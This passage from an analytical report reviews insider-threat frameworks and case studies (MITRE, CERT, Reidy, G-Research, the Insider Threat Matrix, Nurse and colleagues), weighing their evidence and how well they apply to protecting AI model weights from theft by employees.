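In version 2 the Center began to collect "observable human indicators", which Sundar defines as "objective, quantifiable attributes of insiders". CrowdStrike, which helped to develop the idea, lists nine:

- whether the person had elevated permissions
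- whether the company was monitoring them
- whether they worked remotely
- whether they were on a performance improvement plan, a formal last chance for an employee whose work is poor
- how quickly people leave that role
- how long the person had been at the company
- their management level
- their seniority
- their government security clearance

The choice is sensible in one respect, because a personnel department can look up all nine without guessing at anyone's state of mind, and different companies can record them the same way. They also fit the decision to exclude motive, though a performance plan hints at a possible grievance.

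The Center has published no results from them, and in its analysis it describes the human factor as "an area for growth". Results from the cases alone would also be hard to use. Suppose 60% of the insiders on record worked remotely. That would be a warning sign in a company where 10% of staff work remotely, but not in one where 60% do. Companies also tend to catch the people they are watching, so a high figure in the monitoring field might mean that their suspicions were good, or only that nobody looked at the rest.

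### The insiders nobody caught

The whole collection has the same problem. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Insider Threat TTP Knowledge Base* (2024), the project's code repository, describes its subject as "detected and documented" actions. An insider's action enters the list only if a company notices it, someone writes it up, and the company agrees to share it. Each step removes some kinds of cases more than others.

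Suppose 100 insiders steal files by USB drive and another 100 through a cloud service their employer has approved. If companies catch 40 of the first group and 5 of the second, USB drives account for 89% of the known cases but only half of the thefts. A company that relies on the catalog will then buy more USB monitoring and catch and report more USB thefts, so the next edition will seem to confirm the first.

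The Center acknowledges that some insiders go undetected for years and that it may not know every technique used by those it records. According to CrowdStrike, the version 1 report also said that security teams detect only what they have trained their analysts to find. This is a fair reason to build the knowledge base, as the Center argues, but the analysts who supplied the cases had the same training. The finding that insiders use simple methods is especially open to doubt, because skilled insiders are the most likely to be missing from the cases.

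The bias matters much less for what the list does contain. If several companies report that employees downloaded files in bulk and took them out on USB drives, then insiders do use that method.

### The probable and the possible

It is practical to plan around probable attacks because security teams have limited money and attention, and a clever person can think up endless attacks. In *MITRE partners build insider threat knowledge base*, Baker quotes Frederick the Great: "He who defends everything defends nothing."

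This suits a bank. Suppose a bank loses $200 to each of 2,000 small frauds a year, or $400,000 in total. (These figures and the next are invented for illustration.) If it knows the most common methods, it can decide where to put its checks, and halving the number of frauds would save it $200,000. It can also see within a year whether the checks are working, and if it has overlooked an unusual method, it loses another $200.

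An AI developer mainly fears a rare but very damaging theft. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that an insider steals the weights of its best model, and that the theft would cost it $1 billion. The expected loss is $10 million a year, 25 times the bank's, yet the developer has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a theft. A ranking by frequency misses this risk because it leaves out the damage.

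An employee who takes $200 probably hasn't studied the bank's defences, but someone who plans for months to steal a model may well read a public list of the techniques that companies watch for and choose one that isn't on it. Such a person could use the gaps in this list, which has no entry for reading data from a cloud provider's storage service (T1530) or for copying data to another account with the same provider (T1537). Both are obvious ways to steal weights that a company keeps in the cloud.

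The Center's rule is still useful to a developer because even a theft with extraordinary consequences can use an ordinary method. Manning, for example, copied files to a rewritable CD. A developer that lets staff plug USB drives into machines that hold weights should fix that before it addresses more exotic methods. It then has to consider what else its own staff are able to do, whether or not anyone has been caught doing it.

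### MITRE's behavioural programme

MITRE has a second insider programme, Insider Threat Research & Solutions, which disagrees with much of this approach. Its chief scientist is Deanna Caputo, and its staff include behavioural scientists as well as security engineers. In a leaflet from March 2024, the month the Center released version 2, MITRE (2024) stated that no comprehensive, data-driven framework for insider threats existed. It also stated that frameworks for external adversaries "do not work for insider threat", because insiders hide harmful acts in legitimate work and often break no rule. The Center's project covers little beyond computer systems, so it may not count as comprehensive and does not clearly contradict the first claim. The second claim is harder to reconcile with the project, because the Center built its list on ATT&CK.

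The programme's main argument is about what can be inferred from cases. MITRE distinguishes a behaviour seen in a single case from a characteristic, which is a pattern across many known insiders. An indicator is a characteristic that is also unusual among the rest of the staff, and a detector is a practical way to observe it. Single cases mislead because nobody knows whether a given behaviour was related to the crime, and organisations that rely on them end up "chasing the last insider". Collections of cases are better, but behaviour common among insiders may also be common among other staff. For example, an employee who sends files to a competitor does many of the same things as one who sends files to a client.

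In these terms, the knowledge base contains characteristics. The Center has gone beyond single cases and, like the programme, distrusts famous ones, but it has no figures for honest employees. Staging 500 files may be typical of thieves, for example, but without those figures we can't tell whether it is also typical of people who are about to change laptops.

To get such a comparison, the programme ran experiments with real employees on live company networks in 2008, 2018 and 2021. MITRE's *Data-Driven Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024) describes the last two. In 2018, 150 employees in the office searched for and collected sensitive information, some maliciously and others as part of their jobs. In 2021, another 150 did the same from home, and the malicious participants also removed the information. The design avoids the bias towards insiders who get caught, because the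 researchers knew from the start who was malicious.

The researchers used interviews and questionnaires to identify 24 ways of taking data out and 76 ways of avoiding discovery or blame. Many of these methods broke no rule. Many of the ways of taking data out appeared in the logs, but the researchers had difficulty telling malicious uses from normal ones. They concluded that detecting exfiltration is unlikely to be worth the effort on its own, and that programmes should look harder at what insiders do beforehand. This earlier behaviour was more promising, because malicious employees searched for and collected information differently from colleagues with the same task. Working at odd hours was a poor indicator of malice unless it was extreme.

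The researchers also tested whether the order of actions, which kill chains depend on, helps identify malicious participants. They generated 5,957,005 sequences from about 8,000 activities, and only 13 looked potentially useful. With so many sequences, some could look useful by chance, so those 13 need a fresh test. MITRE advises programmes to look for risky activities that occur together, in any order.

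These experiments are limited because the participants didn't risk prison or their careers, and they had a task to complete, whereas a real thief can wait for a better moment. An engineer who already knows where the weights are also doesn't need to search for them as participants searched for documents, so the most promising difference between malicious and honest staff might disappear in the case that worries an AI developer.

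Outsiders can't check most of the programme's work. MITRE's *Media & Publications* says that the programme doesn't publish most of its research, partly to avoid helping adversaries. Heads of insider risk programmes can request the list of 100 techniques for free. The programme is also building its own framework from closed cases that companies and government agencies send to a laboratory with no connection to outside networks. MITRE will share the framework only with vetted users, and MITRE (2026) still listed it as "coming soon". Secrecy does address one weakness of the Center's public list, which is that careful thieves can read it too. But it also means there are no published figures to support MITRE's claim of "exceedingly low" error rates for its combined indicators.

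## What do CERT's case studies show about how insiders come to act?

Motive is a main subject for CERT's researchers, although the Center for Threat-Informed Defense left it out of its knowledge base. For each case, CERT's researchers try to record the insider's dealings with colleagues, unmet expectations of the job, signs of planning and any accomplices, as well as what the insider did on the computer.

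### Where the cases come from

CERT began its research on insiders in 2001 through a joint study with the US Secret Service, whose psychologists worked with CERT's security specialists. The Secret Service supplied the files on the first 150 cases. All of them took place between 1996 and 2002 in American critical infrastructure, which includes banks and telecommunications companies.

CERT has since added cases from court records, news reports, investigators' notes and interviews, including some with convicted insiders. *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (Cappelli, Moore and colleagues, 2009) reports a collection of about 250 cases. *An Analysis of Technical Observations in Insider Theft of Intellectual Property Cases* (Hanley, Dean and colleagues, 2011) reports more than 550, *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats* (Silowash, Cappelli and colleagues,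 2012) more than 700, and that guide's *Sixth Edition* (CERT National Insider Threat Center, 2018) more than 1,500. The collection had doubled again by 2021. This growth is a poor guide to how common insider attacks are, because it depends on how hard CERT looks for cases and because CERT widened its definition to include accidents and workplace violence.

Gardner and colleagues describe CERT's collection as publicly disclosed incidents in which a court convicted the insider or found them liable. That makes the facts easier to trust than a company's anonymous report, but it excludes most incidents. Hanley and colleagues cite a survey CERT helped to run, in which organisations said they had handled 72% of insider events internally, without taking legal action or involving the police. CERT's cases therefore cover only insiders who were caught and whom a prosecutor or plaintiff chose to take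 to court.

CERT sorts deliberate attacks into four main classes. Theft of intellectual property means taking material such as source code, designs or business plans. Sabotage means using computers to harm an organisation or a person. Fraud means changing data for personal gain, or stealing data to commit crimes such as identity theft. CERT handles the fourth class, espionage involving classified information, separately, although *Comparing Insider IT Sabotage and Espionage* (Band, Cappelli and colleagues, 2006) examines it alongside sabotage. Industrial espionage falls under theft of intellectual property, so CERT's models of theft can apply to an engineer who steals model weights for a foreign company.

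The classes differ greatly. Cappelli and colleagues compared three of them under slightly different names. Their "theft for business advantage" is roughly theft of intellectual property, and their "theft or modification for financial gain" is roughly fraud.

| | Theft for business advantage (24 cases) | Sabotage (80 cases) | Theft or modification for financial gain (77 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical job | Scientist, programmer or engineer (71%), sales (29%) | System administrator or other technical post | Data entry, customer service |
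| Employment at the time | 75% current staff | Mostly former staff | Nearly all current staff |
| Access | 88% authorised | Mostly unauthorised | Over 75% authorised |
| Usual time and place | Working hours, at work | Outside working hours, remotely | Working hours, at work |
| Recruited by an outsider | Under a quarter | None | Half of those who stole data, under a third of those who changed it |

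An engineer who copies weights for a new employer most resembles the first column, which has by far the fewest cases.

### The entitled independent and the ambitious leader

The CERT team wrote on InformIT that they had found one distinct pattern in almost every sabotage case, but no single pattern for theft, so they settled on two overlapping ones. *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2011) developed both from 48 American prosecutions. *Insider Theft of Intellectual Property for Business Advantage* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2009) had tried an earlier version on 35 cases. The researchers worked by group discussion and drew the results as cause-and-effect diagrams, in which some factors strengthen each other in a loop.

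In 27 of the 48 cases, CERT identified an "entitled independent", someone who acts mainly alone and takes information to a new job or a side business.

1. An employee joins the company wanting to contribute and puts time and effort into a product.
2. The employee starts to feel that the product is partly theirs. In a person already inclined to feel entitled, more work strengthens that feeling, and so can praise. One of the researchers met a man at significant risk whose employer had told him he had saved the company "millions of dollars".
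3. The company turns down a request for a raise, a promotion or a move, or threatens layoffs. The employee becomes dissatisfied, less loyal and more interested in other jobs.
4. A competitor makes an offer. The employee now has a use for the information and wants it more.
5. The employee takes a copy. Fear of discovery could prevent this, but the people in these cases showed little of it.

Only the last step has to involve the company's computers, and it corresponds to the end of Lockheed Martin's kill chain. An employer using the model therefore has earlier chances to act, provided that the earlier steps do lead to theft.

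The evidence for them is uneven. Three-quarters of the 27 stole information from their own area of work, which fits the idea of ownership but would also be expected if people steal whatever they can reach. A third had expressed dissatisfaction, so the third step is often either absent or hidden. The job offer isn't essential either, since 37% took the information with no particular plan, in case they ever needed it.

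Entitlement is the hardest part to establish. Moore and colleagues relied on interviews in some cases and on the finding that 60% of the 27 insiders had helped to develop what they stole or had signed an intellectual property agreement covering it. A signature shows that the employer had raised the question of ownership, not that the employee felt like an owner. Most honest engineers have also helped to develop the things they work on, and these cases, like those in the Center's knowledge base, include no honest staff for comparison. Moore and colleagues call their results hypotheses and warn that case studies of this kind cannot support confident claims about insiders in general.

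In the other 21 cases, an "ambitious leader" recruited other insiders to steal information for some larger purpose. Moore and colleagues model how the leader plans the theft and gains more access, and how the organisation finds out. A leader who wants a complete product, and not only the part they worked on, may need files that only colleagues can open. Moore and colleagues treat thefts that benefit a foreign entity separately.

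In some thefts of this sort described by Cappelli and colleagues, an employee took information, resigned, and then recruited people still at the company to take more. Another insider set up a side business to pass trade secrets to a company owned by a foreign state. He kept his name off the founding papers and gave a post office box as the address. In about half of their 24 cases, the thief worked with at least one other insider. This weakens two-person authorisation, the rule that a second authorised person must approve an action, because that person may be part of the plan. The rule still forces a lone thief to find an accomplice, and the person they approach may report them.

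### Authorised access and the weeks around resignation

Two of CERT's figures from those same 24 theft cases matter particularly to an AI developer. First, 88% of the thieves, or 21 people, had authorised access to the information when they took it. The other three had already left the company. Second, almost 70% of the thefts took place within three weeks of the thief's resignation. Nearly 80% of the thieves had already accepted another job or started a competing company.

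The percentages are rough because they come from only 24 cases, which date from 1996 to 2007 and are not a random sample of all such thefts. Even if they were, the true share with authorised access could plausibly be from about 68% to 97%, and the share close to resignation from about 45% to 85%. The finding on access is still fairly safe because it is consistent with much other evidence, including the rarity of break-ins among Ihanus's insiders.

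The finding on resignation is useful even if it is only approximately right. Suppose 200 employees can copy a company's weights and 30 of them resign each year. Reviewing the three weeks on either side of each resignation means examining 180 person-weeks of activity out of 10,400, or less than 2%. If the old pattern held, that share would contain more than half of the thefts. But the company can't rely on a resignation as a warning, because it usually learns of one when the employee hands it in, and by then the copy may already exist. It can still look back through its logs, if it has kept them, and perhaps recover a drive or go to court before anyone uses the files.

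None of the 24 thieves used system or database administrator privileges to steal, and Cappelli and colleagues conclude that these cases do not support the widespread fear of administrators. But even if the sample were random, finding none in 24 would be compatible with administrators committing up to 12% of thefts, at 95% confidence. Administrators are also better placed than most to avoid detection, since some of them control the logs.

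CERT's figures on how thieves remove information must be adapted before they apply to model weights. In 50 thefts of intellectual property, Hanley and colleagues found that 30% of the insiders used work email, 30% used removable media such as USB drives, and 28% used remote access to the company's network. In the larger 2021 collection, Gardner and colleagues counted 141 incidents involving email, 90 involving removable media, 80 involving paper, 61 involving the web and 42 involving word of mouth. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense put USB devices first, so the ranking depends on whose cases one counts. Email, paper and speech are impractical for stealing a two-terabyte file, so an insider would need a drive or a large network transfer. The first three routes still matter for smaller secrets, such as how a company trained the model.

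### Sabotage comes after a grievance

Saboteurs usually have a grievance before they make any technical preparations. In more than half of the 80 sabotage cases, other people had seen the insider as disgruntled. Most of the insiders acted out of revenge for an event at work, such as a dismissal, a demotion, a dispute or a disappointing bonus. Many had quarrelled with colleagues, missed work or let their performance slip before the attack. About 30% then made technical preparations, especially if they expected to lose their jobs. They planted logic bombs (programs that do damage at a set time or event), damaged backups, or created secret accounts for later use.

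Silowash and colleagues describe a contractor who worked as a programmer and engineer at a mortgage company. The company told him it would end his contract because of a mistake he had made, but let him finish the day. Before leaving, he hid a logic bomb in a trusted script. It was set to switch off the monitoring alerts three months later and erase the data on 4,000 servers, including the backups. Another engineer found it five days after the contractor left.

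Most saboteurs no longer had authorised access when they attacked, so they had to go through more of the steps that kill chains describe. Only 30% used their own username and password, while 43% (about 34 of 80) compromised an account, for example by using a colleague's password or a secret account they had set up earlier. Ihanus found credential access in only six cases, although 33 involved sabotage or tampering, so his totals for the rarer technical stages are probably too low for sabotage. An intrusion kill chain fits reasonably well when a dismissed administrator comes back through a hidden account.

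Saboteurs and thieves therefore call for different defences. Employers would have stopped many of the saboteurs by closing all their accounts before telling them they had lost their jobs, and by looking for accounts that nobody could explain. Neither measure would recover information that a thief had copied the week before.

### The critical-path model

A better-known model of how people become insiders is the critical path, which Eric Shaw and Sellers set out in 2015. It has four main elements, each of which adds to the risk that a person will eventually do harm. The person has predispositions, such as a personality trait that makes conflict more likely, and then faces stressors in private life or at work. The person begins to behave in ways that worry others, and the organisation responds badly. In *The prince of insiders*, Whitty, Ruddy and colleagues (2024) list the person's networks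 and the wider setting as further factors in such models.

The last element makes the employer partly responsible. In *Behavioral Risk Indicators of Malicious Insider Theft of Intellectual Property*, Shaw and Stock (2011) distinguish between organisations that miss the problem, respond too weakly or respond too strongly. CERT's sabotage cases include examples of most of these failures. Some managers didn't notice the trouble or ignored it, and others imposed sanctions that made the employee's behaviour worse.

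The critical path resembles a kill chain, except that an insider can skip steps in it. An outsider has to deliver malicious code before running it, but an insider can steal files without experiencing any stressor. Removing a stressor may lower the risk, but the insider can still reach the files. The path also gives little help in identifying who will steal, because most people who have a difficult temperament, a divorce and a tactless manager never steal anything.

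CERT's cases support the model less than they seem to. Shaw, a clinical psychologist, was a visiting scientist at CERT and helped write its model of theft, so the two bodies of work are not independent. It is also unclear from the 2021 counts whether the stressors came before the decision to act. Gardner and colleagues list the most common stressors as termination, with 375 incidents, and resignation, with 245. A change of position inside the company (55), a merger or acquisition (43) and new financial problems (33) were much less common. But an engineer may resign because of an existing plan to take files to a rival, in which case the resignation didn't lead to the theft. The most common "concerning behaviour" in the same collection, with 89 incidents, is going to work for a competitor, which an employer often discovers too late for it to serve as a warning.

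### Whitty's evidence for several paths

Whitty and colleagues examined the order of events in 86 cases of intellectual property theft, nearly all from American courts. They sorted the events described in the court documents into 41 kinds, such as seeking other work, downloading data and travelling overseas. They then tested which kinds directly followed which others more often than expected by chance.

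In CERT's case studies, thieves took steps in different orders and sometimes repeated them, rather than following a single sequence. Four times a thief approached a competitor and then travelled overseas, and five times the travel came first. Unauthorised access also occurred both before and after approaches to competitors. Many thieves stayed in their jobs after the first theft and stole again, and some sold the information in portions or to more than one buyer. Others had joined the company to steal.

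These results are good evidence that thefts can unfold in different ways, since a few clear counterexamples are enough to refute a single order. They are a much weaker basis for prediction. The transitions that Whitty and colleagues report occurred three to six times each, and 41 kinds of event can form 1,640 ordered pairs, so some transitions may have recurred by chance, as with MITRE's sequences. Monitoring that looked for a trip abroad followed by a call to a competitor would also flag many innocent salespeople.

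The findings of Whitty and colleagues conflict with CERT's less than their paper suggests. They present their results as contradicting earlier research, in which thieves take the information and leave abruptly, but just under a third of CERT's 24 thieves also stole over a period of more than a month, half of those for a side business. The findings do change the advice, because a company that reviews only departing staff would miss someone who stays and keeps selling information.

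The study can't show whether the critical path is right, because Whitty and colleagues didn't examine personal or organisational stressors, which make up much of that model. A thief whose actions form a loop may still have started with a grievance that isn't in the court file.

They also claim that thieves may look like charming star employees rather than disgruntled ones. To test this, they asked ChatGPT-4 to rate thieves' quoted words on a questionnaire for Machiavellianism, a tendency to charm, deceive and manipulate other people. Only 29 of the 86 cases had enough quotations to rate. The average score was 3.82, compared with 3.35 in the general population, which would put the typical thief above roughly three-quarters of people.

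This comparison is shaky. The population figure is a norm for the questionnaire, while the thieves' scores come from a language model's reading of quotations in court documents, where lawyers have good reason to include the most deceitful remarks. A fairer test would give the model quotations from honest employees in similar lawsuits. None of the 41 events measures job performance, and Whitty and colleagues rely on an earlier study by Whitty for the "star" part.

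CERT's cases lend the idea some support. Two-thirds of the entitled independents had expressed no dissatisfaction, and the man whose employer credited him with saving millions was presumably in good standing. These cases show that an AI developer would be unwise to exempt its most admired researchers from the usual checks, though they don't show that star employees are more likely to steal than their colleagues.

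Several behaviours that Whitty and colleagues recorded leave little or no trace in a company's logs. One contractor at a medical facility photographed personal records on his screen and sent the pictures to accomplices abroad. Other insiders gave talks to audiences that included rival companies. A phone camera can capture a page of code or the settings for a training run, though it is impractical for copying a trillion weights.

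### The 22 practices

CERT bases the advice in the *Common Sense Guide* on its cases. The first edition, in 2005, had 12 practices, and the seventh has 22. The table groups them by when they apply, with the guide's numbers in brackets.

| When | What the organisation should do |
|---|---|
| Groundwork | Know its critical assets (1), set up a formal insider risk programme (2), include outside partners in risk assessments (6), learn from past incidents (22) |
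| From hiring onwards | Watch for suspicious or disruptive behaviour and respond to it (4) |
| During employment: managing people | Enforce rules consistently (3), deal with problems at work (5), take care over social media (7), reduce stress and mistakes (8), train staff (9), offer positive incentives (21) |
| During employment: limiting access | Manage passwords and accounts (10), restrict privileged users (11), control remote access (13), separate duties and grant only necessary access (15), set terms for cloud services (16), control changes to systems (17) |
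| During employment: detection and recovery | Monitor staff activity (12), establish what is normal (14), keep secure backups (18), limit exfiltration (19) |
| On departure | Follow a full termination procedure (20) |

Sixteen of the 22 practices apply mainly to people who already work for the organisation, whereas Hutchins and colleagues wanted defenders to concentrate on the time before an intruder has a foothold. An AI developer could sensibly start with the first practice, which involves establishing who has authorised access to each critical asset, what kind of access they have, how often the organisation audits that access and how it can revoke it.

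Gardner and colleagues treat all this as risk management. They argue that no organisation has enough money to prevent every incident, so it should decide how much loss it can accept and be ready to keep operating after an attack. This approach works better for sabotage than for theft, because a backup can restore deleted weights but can't make stolen ones secret again.

CERT arrived at its practices by asking, for each case, what might have prevented the attack or revealed it sooner. This is a reasonable way to find candidate measures, and the recommendations mostly agree with ordinary good management, but it does not test how well they work. The cases include only attacks that happened, not those a practice prevented, and almost any missing precaution looks decisive in hindsight.

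### Positive deterrence

Most of the guide relies on restricting or watching employees. Practice 21 instead uses what CERT calls positive deterrence. The idea is that people who feel their employer treats them well have fewer grievances and less reason to do harm.

In 2016, CERT studied whether insider incidents were less frequent where staff felt supported by the organisation, engaged in their jobs and connected to their coworkers. Its National Insider Threat Center offers evidence from an analysis of past incidents and a survey. The analysis used five-point scales to rate how closely an insider's interests matched the organisation's. The survey found that insider misbehaviour tended to be lower where staff felt more supported by the organisation.

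This correlation has more than one possible explanation. Good treatment may prevent misbehaviour, misbehaviour may lead managers to withdraw their support, or well-run companies may both treat their staff well and have better security. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to follow companies over time, and preferably change how only some of them treat their staff.

If better treatment of employees does reduce insider attacks, it should reduce sabotage more than theft. More than half of the saboteurs in CERT's cases seemed disgruntled, while only nine of the 27 thieves CERT calls entitled independents had expressed dissatisfaction. If better treatment had stopped all nine, the other 18 thefts would still have taken place, though some of those thieves may have had grievances they never mentioned. Better treatment could also have an unwanted effect. In CERT's model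 of theft, an employee starts out committed to the work and feels more ownership of it with effort and praise, so a policy that makes people more engaged could strengthen the feeling that leads some of them to take a copy.

Treating staff fairly is still worthwhile, because it has other benefits and, unlike most security measures, doesn't slow honest work. But it does little to stop a planted insider, and it may do just as little to stop a contented researcher who receives a very large offer.

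## Do attack models built for insiders describe them better?

CERT's models explain how a person comes to steal, while a kill chain describes what an attacker does to a computer system. Since 2013, several security practitioners and one group of academics have tried to cover both in a single model. These models describe insiders better, mainly because they start with a person who already has access. There is much less evidence that they lead to better defences.

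### Reidy's four stages

Patrick Reidy, who had recently been the FBI's chief information security officer, spoke at the Black Hat security conference in July 2013. In his talk, *Combating the Insider Threat at the FBI*, he called the intrusion kill chain "excellent for attacks" but said it "doesn't exactly work for insider threats". He argued that firewalls, antivirus software and intrusion detection look for broken rules, and an insider may not break any. *FBI Outlines Recommendations for Insider Theats #rsac* (Kerner, 2013) reports that Reidy went further at another conference that year, saying that in over 20 years of cases he had never dealt with an insider who ran hacking tools or escalated their privileges.

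He proposed four stages instead, along with signs that the insider is hiding something.

1. Recruitment or tipping point: someone recruits the employee, or the employee goes from "good" to bad. The employee may start to conceal contacts with outsiders.
2. Search: the insider looks for the data, perhaps with vague searches or by asking coworkers to find it. The more the insider already knows, the less time this takes.
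3. Acquisition: the insider collects the data, and may encrypt it or change the file extensions.
4. Exfiltration: the insider takes the data out on paper, discs or USB drives, by email or over the network. Transfers outside working hours, or downloads spread over several sessions, may be attempts to avoid notice.

Reidy splits Lockheed Martin's last stage into three and adds one stage about the insider before them. He covers sabotage only by calling his own last stage "exfiltration / action".

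Reidy's figures come from 65 espionage cases. About 5% of the spies, or three people, had joined their organisation with bad intentions, and only one case involved a system administrator's privileges. That supports a model in which trusted employees develop bad intentions after joining and use the access they already have. The pattern doesn't apply to saboteurs. Reidy also cites a CERT finding that 90% of those who sabotaged computer systems were system administrators.

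The FBI also compared a test group of the 65 cases and over 200 "non-model employees" with the rest of its computer users. The average amounts of data leaving by five routes did not differ between the groups. When analysts compared each person with their own past behaviour, 21% of the test group had unusual volumes more than once in 90 days, against 12% of the others. An alarm based on this measure would flag 120 of every 1,000 ordinary employees. The 21% figure may also be a poor guide to how spies behave, since most of the test group were employees with some other mark against them.

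### G-Research's matrix

G-Research is a European finance research company that worries about losing its own intellectual property. Its *Introducing the Insider Attack Matrix* (2021) extends Reidy's chain using about 50 incidents, many from CERT's book of insider cases. The matrix's stages are recruitment or turning point, search, defence evasion, initiation, execution and aftermath. Initiation covers either collecting data or preparing an attack, and execution covers either exfiltration or damage, so the stages fit sabotage as well as data theft. The matrix lists techniques under each stage in the style of ATT&CK.

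Reidy had already listed signs of concealment, but G-Research makes concealment a separate stage that includes deleting logs, shredding paper and asking colleagues to skip their checks. The company argues that an attempt to hide something may be enough on its own to start an investigation. This is persuasive when someone wipes a log, but much less so when someone encrypts a file, since many employers ask staff to do that.

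The aftermath includes bragging, making frivolous purchases, resigning unexpectedly and founding a competing company. G-Research says that a large percentage of the attacks it studied went undetected until this stage, but doesn't give the figure. If model weights are stolen, detecting the theft at this stage may well be too late.

G-Research says it focused on things that had actually happened, but one of its sources is *Office Space*, a 1999 film comedy about office workers who defraud their employer. It cites the film for 15 of the examples in its matrix, and for nine of them it gives no other source. The film is the only source for two techniques, last-minute travel and exploiting turbulence at work to avoid discovery. Both are plausible, and Ihanus found unexplained travel among real insiders, but a film isn't evidence that insiders do either. Most of the matrix would remain without those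 two techniques, but it relies so heavily on CERT's cases that it can't count as independent support for CERT's findings.

### The Insider Threat Matrix

A separate project with a similar name has grown much larger. James Weston, an investigations manager at a telecommunications company, and Joshua Beaman, who founded a security training company, launched the Insider Threat Matrix in 2024. Boyle (2024), in *Framework for Mapping Insider Threat Launches*, writes that it borrows terms from policing, because Weston had worked for London's Metropolitan Police. It has five headings:

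- Motive is the reason for the act, such as money or resentment.
- Means are the access, tools or circumstances that make the act possible.
- Preparation is what the insider does to get ready, such as gathering files.
- Infringement is the harmful or forbidden act itself.
- Anti-forensics is whatever the insider does to frustrate an investigation.

These resemble a detective's questions about a suspect more than the stages of an attack. An investigator can start with an infringement and work back to the motive, or leave the motive blank. The insider's permissions also have their own place, under means, which they lack in Reidy's four stages.

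By September 2026 the matrix had more than 800 entries, according to Proofpoint, a security company that sponsors it. That is over ten times the number of techniques in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's knowledge base, but the counts aren't directly comparable because the matrix includes motives and capabilities, while the Center includes only what insiders did in documented cases.

Weston and Beaman describe their procedure in Proofpoint's *The Insider Threat Matrix™*. Anyone may submit an entry, a small team of experienced practitioners reviews it and fits it to the matrix's terminology and structure, and the published entry credits the contributor. They don't mention requiring a documented case. A practitioner could therefore add a method that no company has yet caught, which suits a developer worried about rare thefts. However, a method's inclusion in the matrix is weaker evidence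 that insiders use it than inclusion in the Center's list would be.

Weston's company, Forscie, maintains the matrix and sells up to six sponsorships a year. The first sponsor was Above Security, which sells an insider risk service that refers to the matrix. In its April announcement, Above Security (2026) calls the matrix the "most rigorous open-source artifact in our category". ISACA's *The unwitting accomplice behind the modern insider threat* also recommends the matrix, but it isn't independent either, since it describes the matrix as the work of "a good friend of mine". In August, Above Security and Forscie added a companion matrix for AI agents, with 166 entries. Above Security (2026) says the entries draw on what it observes through its product at customers, but outsiders can't check those observations.

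### The framework of Nurse and colleagues

Nurse, Buckley and colleagues at Oxford and Leicester published the main academic alternative, the framework in *Understanding Insider Threat*, in 2014, before either matrix appeared. They derived its categories from 80 cases drawn from the news, CERT and a British government security centre, instead of fixing them in advance. They also looked for links between categories, such as the effect of a demotion on someone's state of mind, and aimed for at least 70% agreement with the data before accepting one. They then tried the framework on 99 more cases, which mostly fitted the existing categories.

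The framework has four areas. The catalyst is the event that may push a person towards an attack. The actor's characteristics include personality, past behaviour, state of mind, attitude to work, skills, opportunity, motivation, and role in the organisation. The attack has an objective and a series of steps, each with its own goal. The organisation's characteristics are its assets and vulnerabilities.

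In one example from Nurse and colleagues, an insider finds out which colleagues can open a valuable file, coerces them into helping, uses their credentials, downloads the file to portable media and deletes the logs. The steps are ordered, but some can overlap. For example, the insider might negotiate with a rival company while gathering the files. Each step is linked to the asset it targets and the weakness it exploits. The weaknesses in this theft include a failure to monitor or block downloads to portable media, and an analyst can go directly from such an entry to a control.

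The personal side is harder to fill in. Across the 179 cases, information about the attack and the insider's role was available more than 90% of the time, but information about personality was available only 32% of the time and about past behaviour 11%. An employer trying to complete the whole diagram for a suspect would mostly be guessing. Nurse and colleagues say they were not yet aiming to detect or predict attacks, and they don't specify how disgruntled someone must be to become dangerous.

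According to MITRE's behavioural programme, most insider frameworks fail to combine behaviour with activity on computers, and existing efforts rely on theory or poor data. The first criticism doesn't apply to Nurse and colleagues' framework, but the second is partly fair because so many of its boxes stay empty.

### One theft in four models

Suppose a researcher at an AI company misses a promotion and then gets a job offer from a rival company. She has permission to read a file describing how her employer trained its best model, but she doesn't know where the final version is, so she asks a colleague. She copies the file to her laptop, renames it as a holiday photo and moves it to a USB drive on Sunday. She resigns on Monday. The table shows one reasonable way to classify this hypothetical theft.

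| Event | Reidy | G-Research | Insider Threat Matrix | Nurse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She misses a promotion | Tipping point | Turning point | Motive | Catalyst, then state of mind |
| A rival offers her a job | Recruitment | Recruitment | Motive | Catalyst, then motivation |
| She has permission to read the file | No stage | Authorised access, under data collection | Means | Opportunity and role |
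| She asks a colleague where it is | Search | Search | Preparation | Attack step: gather intelligence |
| She copies it to her laptop | Acquisition | Data collection | Preparation | Attack step: collect the data |
| She renames it | Sign of concealment | Defence evasion | Anti-forensics | Attack step: cover tracks |
| She moves it to a USB drive | Exfiltration | Exfiltration | Infringement | Attack step: exfiltrate, through an open USB port |
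| She resigns | No stage | Aftermath | No heading of its own | Change in relationship with the employer |

All four models cover the copying and the USB drive, but so do Lockheed Martin's last stage and ATT&CK, so a company wouldn't need a model of insiders to think of blocking USB storage.

The new material is in the other rows. The row about the question to a colleague suggests training staff to ask why someone wants a sensitive file. The row about permission may be the most useful to an AI developer, because the researcher may not have needed to read the file at all. If the company had removed that permission, she would have had to find an accomplice or break in. A team working through Reidy's stages could easily miss this, because the researcher already has access when his chain begins.

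### Does a better description lead to better controls?

No published study appears to have tested these models against each other. A fair test would give several security teams the same description of a company, assign each team a different model or none, and ask for a list of controls within a fixed budget. Testers with ordinary employee accounts would then try to steal a file despite those controls. Ihanus's counts compare how many kinds of event each model covers, but adding a stage to a model, such as bragging after the theft, doesn't necessarily add a control that would have stopped the theft.

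The published evidence is much weaker than such a test would provide. Proofpoint reports that one customer cut the number of people its analysts had to review by 97% by linking alerts to the Insider Threat Matrix and looking for three to five related entries instead of single infringements. Looking for combinations is sensible, and G-Research likewise warns that no single technique proves malice. But Proofpoint doesn't say whether any real insider threats were among the people no longer reviewed, and keeping a random 3% would have shortened the list just as much. Proofpoint also didn't compare this customer with one that combined alerts without using the matrix.

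In a part of his talk about user training, Reidy reports that incidents fell 7% in a year, but those incidents were careless mistakes and lost equipment, not deliberate thefts.

Until someone runs a proper comparison, the evidence for these models is worked examples like the one above. Such examples justify using a model as a checklist, which takes little effort, but not preferring the model with the most stages or the longest list of entries.

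### Is a tipping point visible only in hindsight?

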